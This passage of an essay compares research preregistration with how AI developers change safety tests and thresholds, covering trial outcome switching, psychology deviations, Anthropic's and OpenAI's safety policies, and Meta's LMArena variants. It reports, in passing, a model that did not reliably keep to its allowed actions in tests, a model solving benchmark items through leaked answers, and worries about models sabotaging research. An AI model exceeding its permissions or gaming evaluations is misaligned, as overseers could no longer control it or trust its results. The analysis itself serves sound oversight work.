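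The editors had some reason to distrust registries. For one *Annals* trial, COMPare found that two registries and a protocol from the same period each listed a different set of outcomes. If several documents can serve as the plan, the authors can choose the one that fits their results.

NEJM also suggested that any interested reader could compare the paper with the protocol and the registry entry. This took COMPare's researchers between one and seven hours per trial, and even specialists made mistakes. NEJM gave journalists a list of six supposed errors in COMPare's assessment of a hepatitis C trial. For one of these, the registered outcome was the absence of detectable virus four weeks after treatment ended, but the editors pointed to a result from the fourth week of the twelve-week treatment. COMPare said it was right on all six points. It was a party to the dispute, but it had put its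 coding sheets online, and trial authors who checked them found two mistakes in 756 discrepancies.

COMPare planned to keep monitoring the journals after the first six weeks, but it stopped because the work was so heavy and the journals rejected most of the letters.

### Do plans prevent changes?

COMPare could count undeclared changes but not the changes that registration had prevented. The most-cited evidence on prevention comes from trials funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), an American government agency. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, compared 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 on. All of the later trials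 were registered in ClinicalTrials.gov before publication, and none of the earlier ones were.

The later papers also suggest how registration could have caused the drop. In 12 of the 25, the treatment had a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the investigators had been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the results, almost half of them could have claimed success, and the decline might have largely disappeared.

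Kaplan and Irvin considered other explanations. A new drug is less likely to show a benefit when compared with an existing drug than with a placebo, but about the same share of trials used placebos in both periods (60% and 64%). They also doubted that researchers had run out of good drugs, since nearly all the trials tested treatments that earlier evidence supported. They could not rule out that better routine care had left less room for improvement. NHLBI staff had also become more involved, taking part directly in nearly 80% of the later trials.

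The registered trials in this sample are exactly those published after 2000, so anything else that changed around then could have produced the same drop. Kaplan and Irvin say that their design does not allow causal inferences.

Their tables give further reasons for caution. Twelve of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 1997, when Congress passed the law that created ClinicalTrials.gov, so investigators probably registered them after the trials had begun, though before publication. The early and later trials also tended to measure different outcomes. Ten of the 17 early successes were on intermediate measures such as blood pressure, weight or the width of an artery, which a treatment can often shift more easily than the rate of heart attacks or deaths. Only four of the later trials used such a measure as their primary outcome. The early investigators may have picked those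 measures because they had come out well, or they may have run trials with easier goals.

In psychology, Scheel and colleagues compared published registered reports with ordinary papers from the same years. For a registered report, the journal sends the plan to peer reviewers before the researchers collect any data. If the reviewers approve it, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the result, as long as the researchers follow the plan. Scheel and colleagues found positive results in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers, according to *Preregistration in practice*, which compares psychology studies with and without preregistration.

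It also describes two other comparisons, which grouped registered reports with ordinary preregistered studies, whose plans nobody had reviewed. The gaps were smaller: 64% of results were positive against 79% in one comparison, and 48% against 66% in the other. Reviewing a plan in advance may therefore add a good deal to the effect of time-stamping it. But registered reports also remove the effect of journals' preference for positive findings, so the 52-percentage-point difference does not measure post hoc changes alone. Researchers may also choose the format for ideas they expect to fail, or for replications of doubtful findings.

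Parapsychologists, who study claims such as telepathy, had a prototype of registered reports long before mainstream psychology did. Wiseman and Watt (2026) recount in *Study preregistration* that these early reports contained fewer significant results than traditional articles in the field. If telepathy does not exist, the significant results were false positives, and the early format produced fewer of them.

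In a test for dangerous capabilities, by contrast, a plan that prevented convenient changes should lead to more alarming results rather than fewer.

### Undisclosed departures in psychology

Psychologists call any departure from a preregistered plan a deviation, whether intended or not, so their counts of deviations include intended changes, which Good Laboratory Practice classes separately as amendments.

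Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, examined the first 23 articles to receive a "Preregistered" badge in the leading journal *Psychological Science*, between February 2015 and November 2017. These articles had 38 preregistered plans in total. To earn the badge, authors had to declare that a permanent public plan existed, and they could also list any departures from it. The journal did not review the plans.

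Claesen and colleagues could compare only 27 of the 38 plans with the papers. Four of the others were hard to find or existed in several versions, with no clear final one. Seven lacked basic information, and most of these did not describe any statistical analysis. Of the 27 studies, two followed their plans completely and one disclosed every departure. The remaining 24 (89%) had at least one departure that the authors did not fully disclose.

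Undisclosed changes were most common in the statistical analysis (13 studies) and in the rules for excluding participants (12 studies). A researcher who has already seen the data can turn a null result into a positive one by excluding a few participants whose data don't fit the hypothesis.

Claesen and colleagues sent their assessments to the papers' authors, 19 of whom replied, and changed 14 of 162 ratings in response. Some authors had departed from their plans because peer reviewers suggested it, and the reviewers had not asked them to disclose the change. Others thought the details too trivial to mention. Several, for instance, considered it standard practice to remove duplicate entries from the same internet address and had left this out of either the plan or the paper. Claesen and colleagues do not treat the departures as evidence of misconduct, and they point out that these were early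 attempts at preregistration, all published in one journal.

Later studies have found similar problems in larger samples. *The Uptake of Preregistration*, a study of sports science, reports that an examination of 459 registered psychology studies found that 52% left out planned hypotheses and 57% added new ones. In sports science, more than two-thirds of preregistered articles contained hypotheses that were missing from the plan. Of 20 preregistered gambling studies that Claesen and colleagues cite, 65% departed from their plans without disclosing it, but the plans became more specific between 2017 and 2020 and researchers followed them more closely.

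### Plans too vague to break

The count of 24 out of 27 is too lenient in one respect, because Claesen and colleagues gave researchers the benefit of the doubt when a plan was unclear but compatible with the paper. They admit that this is unfair to researchers who wrote precise plans. "We will test the effect with a regression" fits almost any regression run later, so a researcher who wrote that is less likely to be caught changing a variable than one who named every variable.

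Bakker and colleagues scored 105 preregistrations on OSF to find out how tightly they restricted 29 choices that researchers might exploit, such as which measure to use and when to stop collecting data. A plan scored 0 for a choice it left open, 1 for a choice it restricted somewhat, and 2 for a choice it described precisely. To score 3, the plan also had to state that the researchers would do nothing else.

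About half the plans used an almost open form. The rest used a structured form with 26 questions, and staff at the Center for Open Science, which runs OSF, had checked that the answers were complete. The median score was 0.57 for the open form and 0.81 for the structured one. The highest score in the sample was 1.47, although a plan that described everything precisely but did not rule out doing anything else could have scored close to 2.

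In 85% of the open plans, the researchers gave no criterion for drawing a conclusion, such as a significance level, compared with 2% of the structured plans. For missing data, the figures were 81% and 29%. Neither form asked which software or estimation method the researchers would use, and at least 90% of the plans in each group omitted this information. Researchers chose their own form, and the more careful ones may have preferred the longer, structured one. But its advantage tended to be largest where it asked a specific question, which suggests that the questions themselves helped.

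Two people independently read each plan and counted its hypotheses, and they agreed in only 14% of cases. If trained readers cannot agree on how many predictions a plan contains, nobody can check whether the paper reports all of them. Autism research has a similar problem. In *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals*, Poole, Linden and colleagues (2024) found 192 preregistered publications and judged the plans they sampled to be low in specificity.

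If a plan is vague, even a diligent reader who spends seven hours on it will find no departure, because almost nothing the researchers did could have contradicted it. Similarly, if an AI evaluation plan leaves out the token budget, comparing the plan with the results won't reveal a change to that budget.

### Departures with a reason

The current advice to researchers is to depart from a plan when there is good reason, and to let readers judge how much harm the departure does. If the data violate an assumption of the planned analysis, for example, sticking to it makes the paper worse. *RegCheck* (Cummins, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) cites Lakens (2024) for the view that some departures are harmless while others seriously reduce the severity of a test, meaning how likely the test was to expose a false prediction.

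One study in Claesen's sample planned to test 80 children but tested 81 because the researchers recruited an extra child by mistake. They disclosed the mistake, and the test was as severe as planned. In another study, the researchers excluded eight participants under a preregistered rule, then four more who had clearly ignored the instructions. The second exclusion was riskier because the researchers had already seen the answers. They distinguished the two groups in the paper and reported that putting the four back changed none of the results.

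Claesen and colleagues recommend that authors disclose departures from the registered plan in the main text, explain them, and consider reporting the planned analysis beside the new one. They also want common guidelines on which departures matter, because authors and checkers disagreed about differences as small as a few extra participants.

Bakker and colleagues faced the opposite problem in their own preregistered study. Their scoring rules covered blinding, which means keeping participants or experimenters unaware of who gets which treatment. Most open plans never mentioned blinding, so the coders marked the item as not applicable. The structured form had a question about it, and many researchers answered that they would not use it, which the coders scored as zero. The structured form therefore did worse on blinding, a result that Bakker and colleagues considered unrepresentative. They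 kept the preregistered rule anyway, reported the score and explained its cause. A separate exploratory analysis without this item and two others gave much the same overall result. Readers can ignore the blinding score if they find the explanation convincing, and they do not have to wonder whether the researchers rewrote the rule to help their hypothesis.

Psychology, however, has no equivalent of the signed amendment. Researchers usually disclose a departure from the plan in the finished paper, after they have seen all the results. Readers learn that the analysis changed and perhaps why, but seldom whether the researchers decided to change it before collecting data, partway through or after a disappointing first result. A dated update to the registry entry would show when they made the decision.

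### The retracted paper on replicability

In November 2023, *Nature Human Behaviour* published a paper that seemed to vindicate preregistration, *High Replicability of Newly-Discovered Social-Behavioural Findings Is Achievable* (Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues, 2023). Researchers at four universities had spent six years discovering and replicating 16 new findings. They used what UC Santa Barbara, home of one of the labs, described as best practices, including preregistration and large samples. They concluded that their high replication rate justified confidence in these methods. Brian Nosek, a co-author, had also worked on Bakker's study of vague plans.

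The paper described its analyses as preregistered, but two critics, Bak-Coleman and Devezer, disputed this. According to *The preregistration halo*, a post on Jason Collins's blog from before the retraction, the plan did not mention examining the link between rigorous methods and replicability. It also did not define how the researchers would measure replicability, although it described other calculations at length. Nobody could therefore tell whether the researchers had chosen the headline claim before or after they saw that the findings replicated.

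The journal investigated for more than seven months and had retracted the paper by September 2024. Jessica (2024), in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, quotes the retraction notice. The notice cites misstatement of the hypotheses the project was designed to test and a lack of preregistration for the measures and analyses behind the claim in the title.

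The authors had preregistered some of their work, but the label "preregistered" was then also applied to a conclusion that the plan did not cover. A developer could make the same mistake in a safety report by registering a plan for individual tests and then presenting its overall judgement of the model as if that had been preregistered too.

This is the clearest success for public plans among the cases described here. The critics could show what was missing because they could read the plan. But they did so only after the paper had passed peer review at a leading journal, and the subject had attracted unusually motivated readers.

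### Who reads the plan

Reviewers and editors do not check most registered plans. In a survey of medical journal reviewers cited by Cummins and colleagues, only 34.3% said they had looked at a trial's registry information in the past two years. Syed (2025), in *Some Data Indicating that Editors and Reviewers Do Not Check Preregistrations*, examined the open review files of 201 preregistered articles in PLOS journals. *The Uptake of Preregistration* reports that only 18% of the reviewers and editors mentioned the preregistration and 10% discussed how it related to the manuscript.

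One possible remedy is to show reviewers the registered plan. Jones, Adams and colleagues (2022), in *Peer Reviewed Evaluation of Registered End-Points of Randomised Trials (the PRE-REPORT study)*, tested this at 13 medical journals with 419 manuscripts. Each journal began with its usual peer review and later switched to giving reviewers a data sheet with the registration date and the registered primary outcome. Before the switch, 40 of 105 accepted trials (38%) matched a clearly defined outcome registered in advance, compared with 27 of 68 (40%) afterwards.

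The data sheet made no detectable difference, though the sample was too small to rule out a moderate one. The measure of success was also hard to meet, because reviewers could not fix a late registration or a vaguely described outcome and could only advise the journal to reject the paper. Still, these reviewers had the registered outcome, so the result suggests that access alone may not be enough.

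Assigning one person to compare the plan with the manuscript looks more promising. *Discrepancy review* (2022), a feasibility study, tested this at two journals by adding a reviewer to look for undisclosed differences. This reviewer is the closest counterpart in scientific publishing to a GLP quality assurance unit. Across 21 manuscripts, the authors addressed most of the reviewer's comments, and nobody objected to a proper trial of the idea. But the study had no comparison group, and 18 of the manuscripts came from one journal.

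Cummins and colleagues' tool, RegCheck, is meant to reduce the work of comparing a registration with its paper. The user chooses what to compare, such as the sample size or the exclusion rules. RegCheck retrieves the relevant passages from both documents, and a language model judges whether they agree. The user sees the exact passages and can overrule the model.

They advise against simply giving both files to a chatbot. Small formatting changes can considerably alter a model's answers, the manuscript may be confidential, and an early mistake about the hypotheses can carry over into the model's assessment of the analysis. They were still evaluating RegCheck's accuracy in July 2026.

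If the tool works, it will reduce the time it takes to read a plan, which addresses the excuse that reviewers have no time. It will not help with a plan that has too little detail to contradict, or make an editor act on what it finds. COMPare did the reading for free, and the journals still rejected 35 of its 58 letters.

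## Anthropic and OpenAI: changes to tests and thresholds under their safety policies

An AI developer's published safety policy is its nearest counterpart to a registered plan. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. The policy ties capability thresholds to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was the baseline until 2025. ASL-3 adds protection against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy of it.

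Anthropic writes this policy, tests its models under it and judges the results. Its Board of Directors approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to hold the company to account. Anthropic keeps a public page with a dated entry for each revision and links to all nine versions.

### Four shortfalls in the first year

When Anthropic published the second version in October 2024, it also reviewed its first year under the policy and listed four instances where it had not met the full letter of its requirements. Like a GLP deviation record, the list describes and explains each departure and usually includes a remedy, but it omits the dates of the departures.

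Anthropic had promised to evaluate its models every three months, but it finished its latest round three days late because the teams used the extra time to improve their elicitation. The new policy extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. If the teams had already seen scores when the deadline passed, their further work on the prompts was a post hoc change, which would matter more than the delay itself. Anthropic doesn't say whether they had, and it names neither the model nor the deadline. The better elicitation probably raised the scores, which is at least the safer direction.

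The 2023 policy also specified placeholder tasks for testing whether a model could act autonomously. Anthropic replaced them in the same round of evaluations without updating the policy. It conceded that the policy could be read as requiring an update, but called the wording ambiguous. A commenter who went back to the original text in the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* also found it "a bit confusing". In GLP terms, the replacement was an amendment that Anthropic did not record as one. Anthropic said the new tests gave a stronger assessment of the intended benchmark, tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. To check this, a reader would need both sets of tasks and a record of whether Anthropic ran the old set before switching, but the list includes neither.

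The shortfall in elicitation bears most on the conclusions. Some evaluations lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons in writing before it answers, and best-of-N, in which testers take the best of several attempts. Repeated attempts alone can raise an expected score from 5% to 40%, as in the example at the start. Anthropic believed that the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low, and said that it had disclosed the gaps in an internal report and now tracked them systematically. It did not publicly name the evaluations or give scores with and without the missing techniques. Anthropic could have tested its belief by rerunning one of the evaluations with ten attempts per task and measuring the change in score.

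Finally, the policy mentioned a sixfold buffer in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) between the tested model and a dangerous one. In one domain, which Anthropic did not name, the evaluations were not designed to establish this buffer. Anthropic explained that its techniques could not predict such a buffer with confidence, so it had relied on observations and rough forecasts. The rule itself was at fault here, and a deviation record is a good way to find such faults. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the Anthropic blog post that introduced the new version, mentioned the other three instances but not this one.

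Anthropic judged that all four instances posed minimal risk to the safety of its models. That may well be correct, but Anthropic was assessing its own compliance. It concluded that its policies needed more flexibility and that it had to track compliance better. A GLP laboratory would have had to write up each departure when somebody noticed it. Anthropic published its list on the day that a looser policy replaced several of the rules it had failed to meet.

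### The end of prespecified tests

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on October 15, 2024. It replaced prespecified evaluations, which the Board was to approve in advance, with an affirmative case, a written argument that the model was sufficiently far from each threshold. The changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives two reasons for the change: tests chosen in advance might miss new risks or indicate danger too early, and the most accurate tests changed too often for the Board to approve each one.

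The same revision removed the sixfold buffer and a rule about using 1% of compute for elicitation. Anthropic would now match the effort it expected from real adversaries and informally forecast how much further the model might improve. The first version had also required stronger safeguards for a model that could replicate and adapt on its own. Anthropic now considered those safeguards unnecessary at the level of ability it had originally described, and reaching that level would only prompt more tests and faster preparation.

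Anthropic had a year of evaluation results when it made these changes, and it said that its models were still sufficiently far from the thresholds. No model had just failed a test, so there is little reason to suspect that Anthropic changed the rules to allow a release. But version 2.0 made later changes harder to detect. A swap of placeholder tasks was visible in 2024 because the policy specified the tasks. Under an affirmative case, the company can choose the tests, run them and then explain why they are sufficient, and readers may have no earlier public list of tests to compare them with.

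### The security standard before Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025, as its first model under ASL-3. In the preceding eight weeks, it had revised its safety policy twice, and both revisions affected what ASL-3 required.

In 2023, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. It dropped this promise in version 2.1, which took effect on March 31, 2025. Anthropic acknowledged the decision in the changelog, explaining that abilities do not naturally come in discrete levels and that the rule would add needless complexity. The summary on the public updates page mentions only the replacement, a commitment to reconsider all thresholds whenever safeguards go up a level.

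The journalist Garrison Lovely noticed the gap on the day of the release. In *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025), he reports that a spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to the company's formal process for revisions. Anthropic later added that the current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely replied that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", the tests that would show a model approaching ASL-4, and that these were still missing. Anthropic had dated and explained the change and posted a marked-up comparison of the two texts on its site, but its main summary did not mention that a promise had been removed.

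The other revision, version 2.2, took effect on May 14, eight days before the release. ASL-3 requires Anthropic to be highly protected against most attackers who might steal the model's weights. Version 2.1 had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from this requirement. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) excluded every "sophisticated" insider, defined as anyone who has lasting access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access.

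Anthropic's stated reason was that the extra protection would do little against the dangers ASL-3 is meant to address. Amateurs who want help with a biological weapon are more likely to get it by tricking the model than by stealing it, and few employees could steal it anyway. For models able to automate AI research, the main worry was sabotage by the model itself inside the company. The argument has merit, but it is weaker for AI research, because a stolen model that could do a researcher's work would be valuable to a rival with poorer safeguards.

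On its updates page, Anthropic called the change a minor revision of a footnote. Whether it was minor depends on how many employees have this access, and the footnote doesn't include that number. The number also affects the risk from outside attackers, because a criminal who takes over such an employee's account may gain the same access. Anthropic's new controls partly address this by requiring a second person to approve each request for access to the weights.

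Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), its report on the new safeguards, gives no date for the capability tests on Opus 4, so it is unclear whether the company knew the results when it changed the standard. But after the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had decided to give its next most advanced model ASL-3 protection whether or not tests showed that it was necessary. In the accompanying announcement, *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the company said it had still not determined whether Opus 4 required ASL-3 protection.

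The more important result was therefore how well Anthropic's own security met the standard. Outside auditors had already reviewed the initial design of the ASL-3 controls and suggested improvements, so the company knew something about their weaknesses, although it gave no date for these audits either. Anthropic might also have met the old wording. It could have settled this with one sentence in an amendment record, stating whether the controls in place on May 13 satisfied version 2.1.

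The standard also had a numerical criterion, which was much easier to check. Anthropic expected to need roughly 5–10% of its employees to work on security and related areas, and it reported 5.2% at the time of the release. Readers can see that Anthropic narrowly met this criterion, and they would notice if a later version lowered the range to 4–10%.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) is still public on the updates page, alongside version 2.2 and a marked-up copy of the changes.

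### Sixteen employees and the AI research threshold

Version 2.1 had also split the threshold for AI research in two. A model would reach the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of a remote entry-level researcher at Anthropic. It would reach the upper one, AI R&D-5, if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress. To rule out both, Anthropic would accept evidence that a model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours.

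This worked while models failed such tasks. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic determined that Opus 4 had not reached the lower threshold, but it still wrote a pilot of the risk report it expected to need for a model that had. The published pilot (Anthropic, 2025) gives August 20 as the cutoff for evidence and October 26 as the completion date, and it includes a review by METR. Readers can tell from the two dates which findings the company could have taken into account.

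By February 2026, most of the autonomy tests were saturated: models scored too high for the tests to rule anything out. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic had already listed an "internal model use survey" of its staff beside automated tests such as training a language model and writing a compiler. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that Anthropic's determination for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, rested primarily on survey answers from 16 members of its staff.

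On February 10, Anthropic announced that Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold. It acknowledged that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. For example, the LessWrong essay *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* reports that in one automated test, the model used an experimental scaffold to achieve a 427-fold speedup, above the task's 100-fold threshold. A 300-fold speedup corresponded to about 40 hours of expert work, according to the essay.

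*Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, a commentary on the same forum, objects that if a model passes every test for an ability with ease, the company should presume that the model has it or admit that it needed better tests. The company should admit that it needed better tests, but presuming that the model has the ability goes too far, because a test can be good at ruling an ability out and poor at proving that it exists. Every accountant can do long division, for example, but so can many people who aren't accountants.

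Version 2.2 of the policy, still in force on February 10, required empirical tests that gave "strong evidence" that the model lacked the relevant skills. If Anthropic could not make that case, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold. The dispute is therefore about whether answers from 16 employees, whose company wanted to release the model, are strong evidence, and version 2.2 did not set a standard for surveys. A plan written before the survey would have specified the respondents or how to choose them, the exact question, how long they should have used the model, and how many yes answers would count as crossing the threshold. Without that number, 3 yes answers out of 16 could support either conclusion.

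The disputed decision had limited consequences, because Anthropic did much of what it would have had to do if Opus 4.6 had crossed the lower threshold. A model over that threshold needed ASL-3 security and a written case explaining how Anthropic had dealt with the risks of misaligned goals. When it launched Opus 4.5, Anthropic had promised to write sabotage risk reports for later, more capable models, and it published one for Opus 4.6 with its determination.

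Anthropic was more precise about small corrections to the system card, the long report that accompanies a model. In a revised *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card*, it recorded changing the promise about sabotage reports from "all future models" to "all future frontier models" that exceed Opus 4.5, to match the original wording. The entry includes both versions, as the OECD recommends for corrections to a GLP report. In a later revision, Anthropic lowered a score on BrowseComp, a web-research benchmark, from 86.81% to 86.57% and explained why. An improved check had flagged 11 problems that the model solved in unintended ways, and when Anthropic reran them without the leaked answers, the model still answered 8 correctly.

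### Version 3.0 and the moving threshold

On February 24, 2026, two weeks after the determination on Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. In earlier versions, Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models without safeguards that kept risk at acceptable levels, whatever other developers did. In version 3.0, it separated what it would do on its own from what it recommended for the whole industry, and said it could not commit to following the recommendations unilaterally.

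Anthropic justified the amendment by pointing to competition. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the careless developers would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It said this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for. Judged by that reason alone, Anthropic made the amendment early enough, before the situation that would have made it convenient. But by then it also knew that its tests could no longer clearly rule out that a model had reached the lower AI research threshold.

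Version 3.4, the current text, no longer has a threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher. A separate category covers models that could carry out sabotage in high-stakes settings. The remaining threshold for automated AI research is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably include automation. Anthropic also says it cannot yet give much advance detail about which evaluations would determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

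Anthropic documented this change in less detail than smaller ones. The changelog entry for version 3.0 has two sentences, one describing the update as a comprehensive rewrite and one linking to a post with the reasoning. The updates page has marked-up comparisons for version 2.2 and for every revision since 3.0, but none for 3.0 itself. To see which promises Anthropic dropped, readers have to compare its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) with the previous version by hand, or rely on a summary such as *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance.

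In return, Anthropic committed to regular Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals. Under the policy, Anthropic will try not to make these goals less ambitious merely because it has failed to reach them. This is a good rule, but the policy has no similar one for capability thresholds.

Anthropic then revised the AI research threshold twice in five months. Version 3.0 referred to AI compressing two years of progress into one, which readers pointed out could mean two things. In version 3.1, of April 2, Anthropic specified that AI's overall capabilities must advance twice as fast, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. Its example starts with a year in which developers use three times as much computing power and algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. Two such years in one would give a gain of 9² = 81. If AI tools doubled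 only the pace of algorithmic progress, the gain would be 3 × 3² = 27, far below the threshold.

Version 3.4, of July 8, also excluded cases in which AI tools only keep progress from slowing. For example, progress might have slowed to a threefold gain per year without the tools but stayed at ninefold with them. The tools would have doubled the pace, since 9 = 3², but Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, because progress would be no faster than before. It explained that the threshold is meant to mark the start of runaway self-improvement, in which each advance speeds up the next, and that a steady pace need not lead to this.

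Both revisions ruled out readings under which a model could have crossed the threshold sooner. On its updates page, Anthropic described the April change as not significantly altering the substance of the policy, but in the changelog it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the threshold. Anthropic explained the July change better, by describing a specific case and saying how it would decide that case. When it revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May, it said only that the new wording would better track the threat it was concerned about.

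Anthropic revised the AI research threshold on July 8, after publishing its assessment of Claude Mythos 5 in June. Later in July, it reported that its new Claude Opus 5 had research abilities comparable to those of Mythos 5 and did not cross the threshold. When it revised the threshold, Anthropic therefore already had results for a model about as good at AI research as the next one it would judge. This does not show that the revision changed the verdict on Opus 5. Anthropic did not mention the Mythos 5 results in its changelog entry for the revision, and in no entry since 2024 has it stated which test results it had when it made a change.

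### OpenAI's framework and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI has a similar policy, the Preparedness Framework. An April 2025 revision allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase them, and acknowledge the adjustment publicly. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had a footnote with much the same effect. Under both provisions, the company can change what it must do about a test result even if the test and the score stay the same.

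In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was allowed to do. The main thresholds in OpenAI's 2025 framework covered ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Exceeding permissions is a behaviour that a model could show at any level of ability, so a threshold for hacking skill would not determine how many failures are too many.

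A written standard for this behaviour would define a breach and set the highest acceptable rate, for instance one run in a thousand. If OpenAI set such a limit before the tests, the shelving followed its plan, at some disadvantage to the company. If its managers chose a limit after they read the results, the decision was still cautious, but they could accept the same failure rate in the next model without breaking any rule that outsiders could point to.

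### Whether criteria should change

Anthropic's experience supports its argument that criteria must change as knowledge grows. If it had never changed its 2023 policy, it would now be following some bad rules. The sixfold buffer depended on predictions its teams could not make with confidence, and the autonomy tests stopped being informative once models did well on them.

Lovely accepts that a safety plan should be open to revision. He asks for a clear distinction between clarifying a commitment and going back on it, and for prominent notice of any change important enough to involve the Long-Term Benefit Trust. A commenter in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a LessWrong discussion of version 2.0, makes the more basic objection that without predefined evaluations, the company's own employees design the tests as they go, while the company has a strong interest in the outcome.

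Anthropic said it dropped prespecified tests partly because tests improve too quickly for the Board to approve each one. That supports ending Board approval, but not ending the practice of writing tests down beforehand. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could sign a list of tests and pass criteria before each round of evaluations and amend it alone, as an American study director can amend a GLP protocol. Anthropic also objected that predefined tests may miss new risks. That is a good reason to allow additional tests, which such a list would not prevent.

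Anthropic's current policy requires something like a deviation record for safeguards, but not for evaluations. When a Risk Report describes a safeguard, Anthropic must either follow the description or report noteworthy departures from it, even temporary ones, usually in the next Risk Report. Extending this rule to elicitation and pass criteria would cover the kinds of departure Anthropic voluntarily disclosed in 2024.

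The requirement that changes come "before the result is known" needs some adjustment for a company that tests models all year. Anthropic will always know how its last model scored, and it often learns from those scores that a threshold is badly worded. A workable rule would require it to publish a revision before it starts testing the next model. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised to publish changes before they took effect, but under version 3.4 it may publish them on the same day, so the policy no longer guarantees any notice.

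If a flaw emerges during testing, Anthropic could follow the advice Claesen and colleagues give psychologists and report the planned analysis beside the new one. It would judge the first model it assesses after a revision against both the old and new thresholds. For Opus 5, Anthropic would have reported a verdict under the April wording as well as the one under the July wording, and readers could have seen whether the revision changed the verdict.

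## Meta on LMArena: private variants and the published score

A developer may be able to choose which result the public sees even when an outside organisation runs the test. LMArena, a website that ranks AI models by users' votes, gave developers this choice in 2025. University researchers launched the site in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, and it is now called Arena.

### How votes become a score

A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The site then reveals the names. Votes cast after that do not count, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

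The site turns these votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a method for rating players from head-to-head results. Each model has a strength θ, and model A beats model B with probability θ_A / (θ_A + θ_B). The score is 1000 + 400 × log₁₀ θ, so the predicted win rate depends only on the difference between two models' scores. A model with a 400-point lead should win about 91% of the time, one with a 100-point lead about 64%, and one with a 17-point lead about 52%.

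A score based on a limited number of votes has random error. For evenly matched models, its standard error (the typical size of the error) is about 347/√n points after n votes, or about 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000.

### The experimental Maverick

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, which anyone could download. In the launch announcement, which Simon Willison reproduces on his blog, Meta advertised "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". Arena scores resemble the Elo ratings used in chess.

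The experimental version was a different model from the one available for download. Meta acknowledged this in fine print that described the LMArena version as "optimized for conversationality", according to The Verge Today's *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*. After users complained, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles. In them, the model consistently gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder (2025).

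LMArena then added the downloadable version to the leaderboard. It came 32nd, according to a post on X quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. The experimental version had ranked second.

LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to please human voters, and promised to update its own policies. Meta answered that it experiments with all sorts of versions. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that no rule specifically forbade customised models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name.

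An evaluation plan that named the exact model for release would have exposed this substitution. In this case, readers detected it without a plan by comparing the two model names, which were both public.

### Counting the private variants

The unpublished scores were much harder to find. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated how many model versions developers had tried on the site under codenames. Eight of the thirteen authors worked at Cohere, a developer whose models compete there, so they had a stake in the outcome and some inside knowledge.

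LMArena left private tests out of the data it released, so from January to March 2025 the researchers ran a script that opened 5,864 battles, about 150 a day, and asked the models "Who are you?" The site discards votes from battles in which a model reveals its identity, so the questions should not have affected the ranking.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" attributes 27 private variants on the main leaderboard to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. It also attributes 16 variants on the leaderboard for models that handle images to Meta, bringing Meta's total to 43. It found none from academic laboratories.

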